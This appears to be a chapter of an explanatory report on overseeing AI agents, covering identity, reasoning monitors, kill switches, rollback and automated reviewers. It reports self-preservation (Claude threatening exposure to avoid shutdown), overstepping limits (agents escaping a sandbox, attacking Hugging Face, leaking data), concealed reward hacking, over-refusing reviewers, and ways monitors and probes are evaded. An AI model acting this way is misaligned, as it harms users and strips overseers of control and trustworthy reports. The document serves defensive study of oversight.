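An agent identity is a unique, verifiable identifier linked to a person or organisation responsible for the agent. If ten agents and three employees share an account and one of the agents deletes a file, the log shows only that someone using the account deleted it. Separate identities show which agent deleted the file and whom to ask about it.

A name alone is easy to fake, so some agents sign their requests. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and a website checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way, and the internet company Cloudflare offers a service that verifies such signatures. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment in which it runs, so stolen credentials can't be used elsewhere.

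The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services, argues that agents should carry proof of their own identity and of who authorised them to do what, rather than pose as their users. An invoice agent's proof might show that Maria in the finance department allowed it to pay bills of up to $500 until six o'clock. If it uses a second agent to check a bill, the second agent needs proof of a narrower permission that can be traced back to Maria.

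Finding out who is responsible for an agent's actions becomes difficult when a system creates hundreds of agents that each exist for a few minutes. The operator can give each agent a credential that expires with its task, but must keep a lasting record of who was responsible for that agent. Otherwise an investigator may trace an action to an agent that no longer exists and be unable to trace it further.

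A verified identity shows where a request came from, but not whether the responsible person wanted it. If a coding agent obeys the poisoned README, the requests it uses to steal carry the same valid signature as its legitimate ones. An operator could also register agents through a shell company. China's 2026 implementation guide on AI agents calls for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, stated abilities and certification. Such a registry would help deter careless operators only if someone checked the entries and could penalise the people behind them.

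### Why written reasoning can be informative

Logs and identities do not record an agent's reasons. Many current models write out a chain of thought as they work through a problem, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this offers a valuable but fragile way to detect misbehaviour. The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, notes that models often state openly that they are cheating or following a prompt injection. One example is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", where a payment log would show only an authorised transfer.

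They give two reasons to expect models to write down their reasoning. The first is that hard problems may require it. Most language models are transformers, which produce text one small piece at a time. For each piece, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers, and it can return to the lower layers only as text the model has written. A calculation with too many successive steps for those layers therefore has to pass through the written text, much as a person needs paper to multiply long numbers. The model could in theory write in a private code, but it learned from human language and tends to use words in the ordinary way.

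The second reason is habit, since models often think aloud even when they don't need to. This is less dependable, because later training might remove the habit, or a model might learn that someone is monitoring its reasoning. When a task is easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down, harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence of safety. Some dangerous actions are that easy, such as deleting a database with a single command.

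Developers could lose this source of evidence in several ways. A model rewarded only for correct answers may gradually stop reasoning in readable English. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write such reasoning even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Newer designs may also let a model reason at length in numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well others can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version if training makes monitoring harder. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way to measure this, in which another language model grades how readable the reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes.

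### Influences that go unmentioned

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring can fail even on hard problems, where it should be most reliable if models are forced to write down their reasoning. They gave four open models difficult tasks, including a medical diagnosis, and selected cases where the model almost never reached the right answer without a chain of thought. They then compared the model's answers with and without a particular fact about the patient.

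Suppose a model diagnoses a case correctly 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex, and 40% when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, must depend on the patient's sex. In the medical task, at least 19% of correct answers depended on sex and at least 24% on a clinical attribute. The models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning.

This can happen because a model may need the written text for only part of a problem. For example, it might write out a conversion of laboratory values and then take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring will work better when the behaviour of interest itself takes many steps in a row. If they are right, written reasoning is more likely to expose a plan for a long cyberattack than a bias against some job applicants. Their tasks were harmless,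 so the percentages don't indicate how often agents hide misbehaviour.

### Google's mistaken training penalty

Google has published direct evidence that training can make reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. The penalty could train the model to stop mentioning reward hacking, whether or not it stopped doing it.

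Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who tracked only the model's words would have concluded the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the features Google measured, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, so a monitor that relied on its reasoning would have missed about four times as many.

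This was one small run, and Google didn't use it in any production model. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful for monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helps others predict their behaviour, and this worked even on models whose reasoning had become less informative. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring. Some models may already be capable of this. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this at its release because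 the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Translating internal activity into text

The alternative is to examine the calculations inside the model. As a model works, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise the pattern in them for one concept. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of work.

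A probe can find only what its designers thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. One copy of a model turns activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

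This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description might help the second copy reconstruct the numbers but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods, and an investigator would need to do the same before relying on a surprising description.

A model's internal activity can also show whether its good behaviour in a test depends on recognising the test. Henry describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the rate of harmful actions mostly stayed between 0 and 5%, but reached 8 or 9% for some patterns. Suppressing random patterns had no such effect. Anthropic thinks recognising a test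 mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor.

These methods require access to the model itself, which most companies that use agents don't have. Even METR couldn't question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. A model might also learn to evade a probe. In one experiment that Henry cites, researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

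Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no such monitor can be completely reliable. Models calculate with numbers, so any written account of their thinking may be inaccurate, whether the model writes it or a tool extracts it. Mickens therefore recommends sandboxes and rules that track where data came from, because they work without anyone interpreting the model.

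*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, because this has proved difficult. It now focuses on tools that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. The work is urgent partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

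Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated internal activity, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be useful as a second line if they catch problems that monitors of written reasoning miss.

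## Stopping a system and undoing its actions

A monitor that detects a problem reduces harm only if someone can then stop the agent or repair what it has done. When repairs take little time, they can replace advance approval. At the company with 50 agents, reviewing every action would take about 167 hours a day. If 20 actions a day are wrong, and finding and reversing each one takes half an hour, repairs would take 10 hours a day.

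A company that relies on undoing an agent's mistakes loses the benefit of not reviewing every action if it finds those mistakes too late or not at all. How long detection takes largely determines how much damage the agent can do.

### Four ways to limit a mistake

Interruptibility means that a person or program can pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point, and the agent can't prevent it. Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. Staged execution divides an action into steps, so the first effects are small or easy to reverse and each step waits for a check on the one before. A compensating action offsets an effect that can't be undone.

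Suppose a shop uses an agent to update the prices of 10,000 products. The agent could change 100 prices first and wait an hour. If a manager notices that the new prices are ten times too high, they can stop the agent and restore the old price list. Restoring the list doesn't return money to customers who have already paid too much, so the shop also gives them refunds.

The hour's wait helps only if someone notices the error within the hour. If complaints about prices usually take three hours to arrive, the agent will have changed the other 9,900 prices by then. Backups have the same weakness. If an agent starts scrambling customers' addresses and the shop, which keeps seven days of backups, notices only on the tenth day, every backup it still has contains scrambled addresses.

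Rollback can also destroy good work. Restoring last night's database removes today's genuine orders along with the wrong entries. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's related actions so that a program can reverse them together. If an agent reserves stock, books a courier and charges a card for an order that nobody placed, the program can refund the card, cancel the courier and release the stock without affecting other orders. If an agent remembers things between sessions, its operators also need saved copies of its memory that they can restore. Otherwise the agent may keep a malicious instruction and repeat the mistake after every repair.

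### Harm before a halt

If a fault does harm at a steady rate r, takes time D to detect and takes time S to stop, the harm before the halt is

H = r × (D + S).

If an agent wrongly deletes ten files a second, and people take 120 seconds to detect the fault and another 35 to stop the agent, it deletes 10 × (120 + 35) = 1,550 files. It deletes 1,200 of them before anyone detects the fault and 350 while the stop takes effect.

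The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within that time. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so D has to include the time people take both to notice and to decide.

Detection and decision usually take much longer than the halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both periods run to their limit, detection and decision take an hour, and the 35-second halt accounts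 for about 1% of the total.

In the containment failure of 20 September, the stop itself caused most of the delay. An alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot reports, but after the automatic shutdown failed the run went on for another two and a half hours. That incident involved no mass deletion, but its timings can go into the same formula:

| Case | Detecting and deciding | Stopping | Files lost at ten a second |
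|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 120 seconds | 35 seconds | 1,550 |
| Worked example with an instant stop | 120 seconds | 0 | 1,200 |
| Worked example with detection time halved | 60 seconds | 35 seconds | 950 |
| OpenAI's August targets, both used in full | 60 minutes | 35 seconds | 36,350 |
| Timings of the 20 September incident | 18 minutes | 150 minutes | 100,800 |

When the stop mechanism works, detecting the problem takes most of the time before a system halts. A reliable 35-second halt would have ended the September run in under 19 minutes instead of 168, so companies need to test their stop mechanisms as regularly as they test fire alarms.

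Lowering the rate of harm also reduces the total loss. In the worked example, limiting the agent to one deletion a second cuts the loss from 1,550 files to 155, even if detection does not improve.

The formula assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate. If an agent starts other agents that do the same damage, and the rate of harm doubles every 30 seconds, the total harm more than doubles during the last 35 of the 155 seconds, so a faster stop is much more valuable. But stopping the agent doesn't help when a single action does all the harm, as in the one-second password theft.

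### Out of the agent's reach

Like a spending limit, a stop mechanism is useless if the agent can edit it. Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on the open-source agent OpenClaw recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbid them from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a program. Disabling these controls could trap the user.

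Control Room stops an agent's job by denying it further output from its model, which every agent needs to continue. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models examine a job's reasoning and actions and send Control Room the identity of any job that should stop. When that job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay and eventually eliminate it.

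The system also "fails closed". If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. An agent therefore gains nothing by attacking Control Room. However, an ordinary technical fault can interrupt every frontier research job at once.

Cutting off the model prevents an agent from choosing new actions, but it may not end actions already under way. A script the agent started may continue deleting files, and a task it scheduled for midnight may still run. A complete stop also has to end those programs, cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any other agents it has started. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging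 Face. Staff could hardly have stopped so many one by one, so a central record of every running job is valuable.

Backups are safer in a separate account, where the agent's credentials can add new copies but can't change or delete old ones. PocketOS's backups didn't have this separation. Someone also has to practise restoring the backups to make sure it can be done.

An agent may also try to influence the person who controls the switch. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company and gave it a broad goal. Claude learned from internal emails that managers planned to shut it down and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The test shows that putting the switch on a separate machine doesn't fully protect it. An automatic stop, or one that any of several people can trigger, is harder to prevent with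 threats.

### Slowing, isolating and shutting down

If the only response is a complete shutdown, people will hesitate to use it on weak evidence. Graduated responses let them take a less disruptive step immediately and a stronger one if evidence of a problem grows.

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework describes a "containment ladder" of increasingly severe responses. The first step is to limit how often the agent can use its tools. The next is to isolate sensitive resources, for example by cutting the agent off from the customer database. In critical cases, a kill switch shuts the agent down permanently.

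Suppose only one alarm in 20 is real, a shutdown costs $1,000 in lost work, and slowing the agent costs $20. Responding to all 20 alarms then costs $20,000 with shutdowns but $400 with slowing. If the real fault is an agent deleting ten files a second, slowing it to one a second reduces the number deleted during a 30-minute investigation from 18,000 to 1,800. That is a large improvement if the files have backups, but losing 1,800 files without backups may already be a disaster, so in that case the first response should be to remove the agent's power to delete anything.

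The strength of the response should therefore depend on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. OpenAI's monitors can issue an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. No training job should have internet access, so there is little reason to wait for a person's judgment. When an alarm is less clear-cut, the job still pauses unless staff can show that the alarm is false.

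Some problems call for redirecting an agent rather than stopping it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, distinguishes between stopping an agent, referring the problem to a person, and letting the agent try again with a revised plan. Claude Code's users can redirect the agent in the middle of a task. Redirection is often better than a shutdown, because an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Databases can avoid this by treating a group of changes as a single transaction, which either completes fully or leaves everything as it was.

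### What counts as irreversible

An action is reversible in practice if people would notice a mistake in time and could then return everyone affected to an acceptable position with acceptable effort and expense. Reversibility therefore depends on the setting as well as the command. For example, deleting a file is reversible only while a good backup exists. Four hard cases show how much stopping a system and undoing its actions can achieve.

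A leaked password can't be made secret again, but its owner can cancel it so that it no longer works. This compensating action doesn't undo what a stranger may already have done with the password, such as copying data or creating another way in. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public repository. Much private information, unlike a token, can't be replaced. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents also leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. Websites can take such images down, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

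A mail program can hold each message for five minutes before sending it, so that the agent's user can cancel it. The delay causes little inconvenience, but it helps only if a person or program spots the mistake in time. Once the recipient has read the message, the sender can only correct it. A correction is usually enough for a wrong meeting time, but it may do little for a customer whom the agent has accused of fraud, especially if the customer's employer received a copy.

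A pump that delivers a drug slowly is a form of staged execution. If it is giving a wrong dose of 100 milligrams over 50 minutes, a nurse who stops it after 10 minutes prevents 80 milligrams from entering the patient. An injection gives the whole dose at once, so it can't be stopped partway. Some drugs have antidotes, but these compensating actions have limits. Naloxone, for example, reverses an opioid overdose but can wear off before the opioid does. A hospital therefore has good reason to require approval before an injection, even if it lets software make small adjustments to a slow infusion.

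Control Room can refuse every request during a breakdown because a delayed experiment rarely hurts anyone. The same design would be lethal in a ventilator, where stopping is itself the harmful action. A ventilator needs a simple backup controller, such as one that keeps a fixed breathing rhythm that a nurse can adjust. The hospital also has to consider who else can stop the system, because if the ventilator's software depends on a model that another company runs, an emergency shutdown at that company could disrupt the ventilator too.

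### When there is no safe state to return to

The law can give people the power to stop a system and reverse its output, but it can't make every action reversible. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollback will always work for agents. If a kill switch relies on triggers, designers must anticipate and specify them, and agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. Rollback requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

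Kill switches can stop some failures that designers didn't predict. A trigger can be quite general, such as an unusual number of deletions or any contact with the internet, so designers don't need to predict why the agent would do these things. A person can also stop an agent for a reason that nobody wrote down. But an agent that gives customers bad advice at a normal rate may not set off any trigger, and people may not recognise the harm for months.

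The objection to rollback is stronger, because engineers can define a safe state for a database much more easily than for the world around it. If an agent advertises a sofa for $40 instead of $400 and 300 people buy one, the shop can restore the old price in a second. But restoring the database doesn't undo the sales' effects outside it. The shop still has to honour the orders or disappoint the customers, some of whom may have thrown out their old sofas.

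The best reply is to require a person's approval only for irreversible actions. This works even when an action could leave no safe state to return to, because the agent needs approval before taking it. A program outside the agent could enforce the rule on the agent's tool use. For example, it could allow edits to files with backups but require approval before the agent deletes a backup or publishes customer data. The program should treat any use of an unclassified tool as irreversible.

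This default protects against some unforeseen situations, but it produces more requests when an agent is doing something new. A rule that sorts actions by tool can also misclassify actions whose effects depend on their content, because the same email tool can send a lunch invitation or an accusation of fraud.

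## Automated reviewers in place of human ones

An AI model that reads each email before it goes out could make distinctions that a rule based on the tool alone can't. It can check all 20,000 of a company's daily actions without getting tired. But it can still misjudge them, so the company now depends on the reviewer's accuracy instead of its staff's attention. Somebody has to show that the reviewer is accurate enough for the work the agents do.

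### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The best-documented automated reviewer is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach it. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, are on an allowlist and run without a check. The agent can also edit files freely inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad permissions the user has granted, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

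The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one rarely runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. If the classifier saw the explanations, the agent might persuade it that the user had already approved something. Leaving out tool results keeps most prompt injections away from the classifier. In the coding task, the classifier would never read the poisoned README, but it could still block the third command because the developer never asked the agent to send passwords to a stranger.

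When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Auto mode falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, but in an unattended run there is nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended unattended runs at either limit, but according to its current documentation, *Permission modes*, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. The fallback is useful against an agent that keeps trying forbidden things, but not against actions the classifier wrongly allows, because they don't count towards either limit.

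### The March 2026 error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

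The second stage eliminates about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to safety, because the 52 actions came from real sessions, where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. The sample is small, so even if it is representative, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then prepare a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the user's request as permission for it. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of later, similar ones.

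Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current documentation has strict rules about consent. For example, a user who permits a force-push has to name the branch instead of just saying "you can force-push", and the approval normally covers only one action. These rules should help, but the classifier still has to interpret what the user meant.

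### What the error rates mean for 20,000 actions

Suppose the company with 50 agents used a reviewer with these error rates, and 20 of its 20,000 daily actions were wrong. The reviewer would block about 80 of the 19,980 correct actions and about 17 of the 20 wrong ones. Three or four wrong actions would still go ahead each day, or more than 1,200 a year. That might be tolerable if the worst result were a misnamed file, but not if one of those actions could delete the live database. The company would still need limits on what its agents can do.

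The automated reviewer would be a good way to choose which actions people look at. A person would need about eight hours to check all 97 blocked actions at five minutes each. About one in six would be a real problem, compared with one in 1,000 among all actions, so the person would have much more reason to pay attention.

Some automated reviewers choose when to ask a person. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a model to choose whether to execute, refuse or ask a person about each action. Without special training, the strongest general-purpose models they tested chose correctly only about 70–73% of the time. Small open models executed more than half of the actions they should have asked about. The trained model did better, and its operator can adjust how readily it asks.

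### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and deliberately left unclear which targets were permitted. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what was permitted.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. When agents couldn't find the usual command for deleting files, they sometimes got the same result by editing the project's records. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a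 very different kind of work.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in three products on the same tasks. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The reviewers were also inconsistent. In three passes over the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

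Most of these mistakes had a simple cause. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, the user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

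| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Clearer instructions may therefore do more good than a better reviewer. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so no rule was missing, while real users will forget some of their own rules.

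The study also found that hiding tool results from the reviewer can make it miss violations. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search. In a separate test with several models, reviewers given the rules but not the search results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. But an attacker can plant instructions in those results, so showing them to the reviewer reduces honest mistakes but increases exposure to attack. One compromise is for ordinary software to look up the owner and pass only that fact to the reviewer.

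### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

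The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged, so they don't show that auto mode reduces serious harm by more than half. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 sessions in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often just because they run longer. The bias could also go the other way, and we can't tell which from the published percentages.

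Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could go badly wrong. The comparison agrees with the study of 1,053 testers, but it is weak evidence of how much safer auto mode is.

### Shared blind spots

The default reviewer in auto mode is Claude Sonnet 5, so one Claude model usually checks another. If both learned the same mistaken idea of what a command does, the reviewer may approve the mistakes the agent makes because of it. As with the two people who confirm a biometric match, a second reviewer helps more if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

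Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of dangerous actions, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each misses 17% and their mistakes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both miss only 2.9%. If ρ is 0.36, both miss 8.0%.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether factual claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as the correlation. Judging factual claims is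 simpler than judging an agent's actions, so the exact figures may not apply to agents. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites similar evidence from an AI model leaderboard, where two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Reviewers that rely on the same information can also fail together. If three models check a payment against one forged invoice, the forgery may fool all three. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, recommends giving reviewers different sources, such as the invoice and the company's own record of the supplier's bank account. Zanolini also recommends counting how many independent sources support the payment instead of how many reviewers approve it, and including a rule engine that compares the account numbers, so persuasive text on the invoice can't affect its result.

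Adding reviewers also blocks more legitimate work. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer that wrongly approved only one of 448 forbidden requests. Adding a second, less accurate reviewer prevented that mistake but blocked 171 more of the 767 legitimate requests.

### Teams of agents that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents often behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model, even though team members can review each other's work.

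In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a team using the same model scored only 3 points lower on safety than the single agent. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

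Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they often left the problem alone because it was outside their own part of the job, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

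On the sepsis task, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team, averaged over five models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety. When the manager named a coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, the team caught 26 percentage points more sepsis cases. When the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the improvement was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models and tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. Still, their results suggest that a reviewer should be responsible for the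 finished product as well as the individual steps. A classifier that checks one command at a time could approve every command used to build the sepsis program, even though the finished program sends sick patients home.

### Who checks the reviewer?

If a company uses a second AI to check an AI reviewer, the second AI will need checking too, and so on without end. The company can avoid this regress by testing the reviewer on actions for which the correct verdict is already known. People then have to design a few hundred good tests and study the failures, which is much less work than reading 20,000 actions a day.

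Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test a classifier that detects attacks in coding sessions. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real sessions and shared some of those the classifier missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

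Such tests can mislead if they count only how many dangerous actions the reviewer stops. Jing and colleagues tested one small model that blocked all 80 forbidden requests. In 58 cases it failed to produce a readable decision, so the software blocked the request by default, which is sensible. But the model itself correctly refused only 22 requests, and it let through only 10 of the 80 legitimate ones.

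Yang and colleagues encountered the same problem when they replaced Claude Code's reviewer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the new model had refused to answer every time the quick check passed it an action for closer examination, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

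A test also has to separate the reviewer's contribution from the agent's own caution. In a study Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the reviewer switched off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been designed to fool an older Claude model, not the reviewer.

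The company has to repeat its tests whenever the model or the work changes. Anthropic's March figures were for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer the default. Even a well-tested reviewer can lose information it needs. If a user tells the agent "don't push" (don't upload its changes), the classifier enforces this by rereading the conversation before each decision. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop that message. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the classifier's decision.

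## Restraint built into the system itself

A deny rule blocks only actions that someone thought to forbid and that software can recognise. A shop can stop its refund agent from paying more than $50 at a time, but the agent still chooses which customers get refunds. A coding agent in a perfect sandbox can still choose between a careful fix and one that merely makes the test pass. An ordinary program could replace an agent that had no such choices.

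Any useful agent therefore keeps some discretion within its limits, and safety depends partly on how it uses that discretion when nobody is checking its actions. If the limits cap the loss from any one mistake at B, and the agent makes a harmful choice in a fraction p of its tasks, the average loss per task is at most p × B. For $50 refunds, that is at most 50 cents per refund if p is 1%, and $25 if p is 50%. A spending limit lowers B but does not change p, which depends on the agent.

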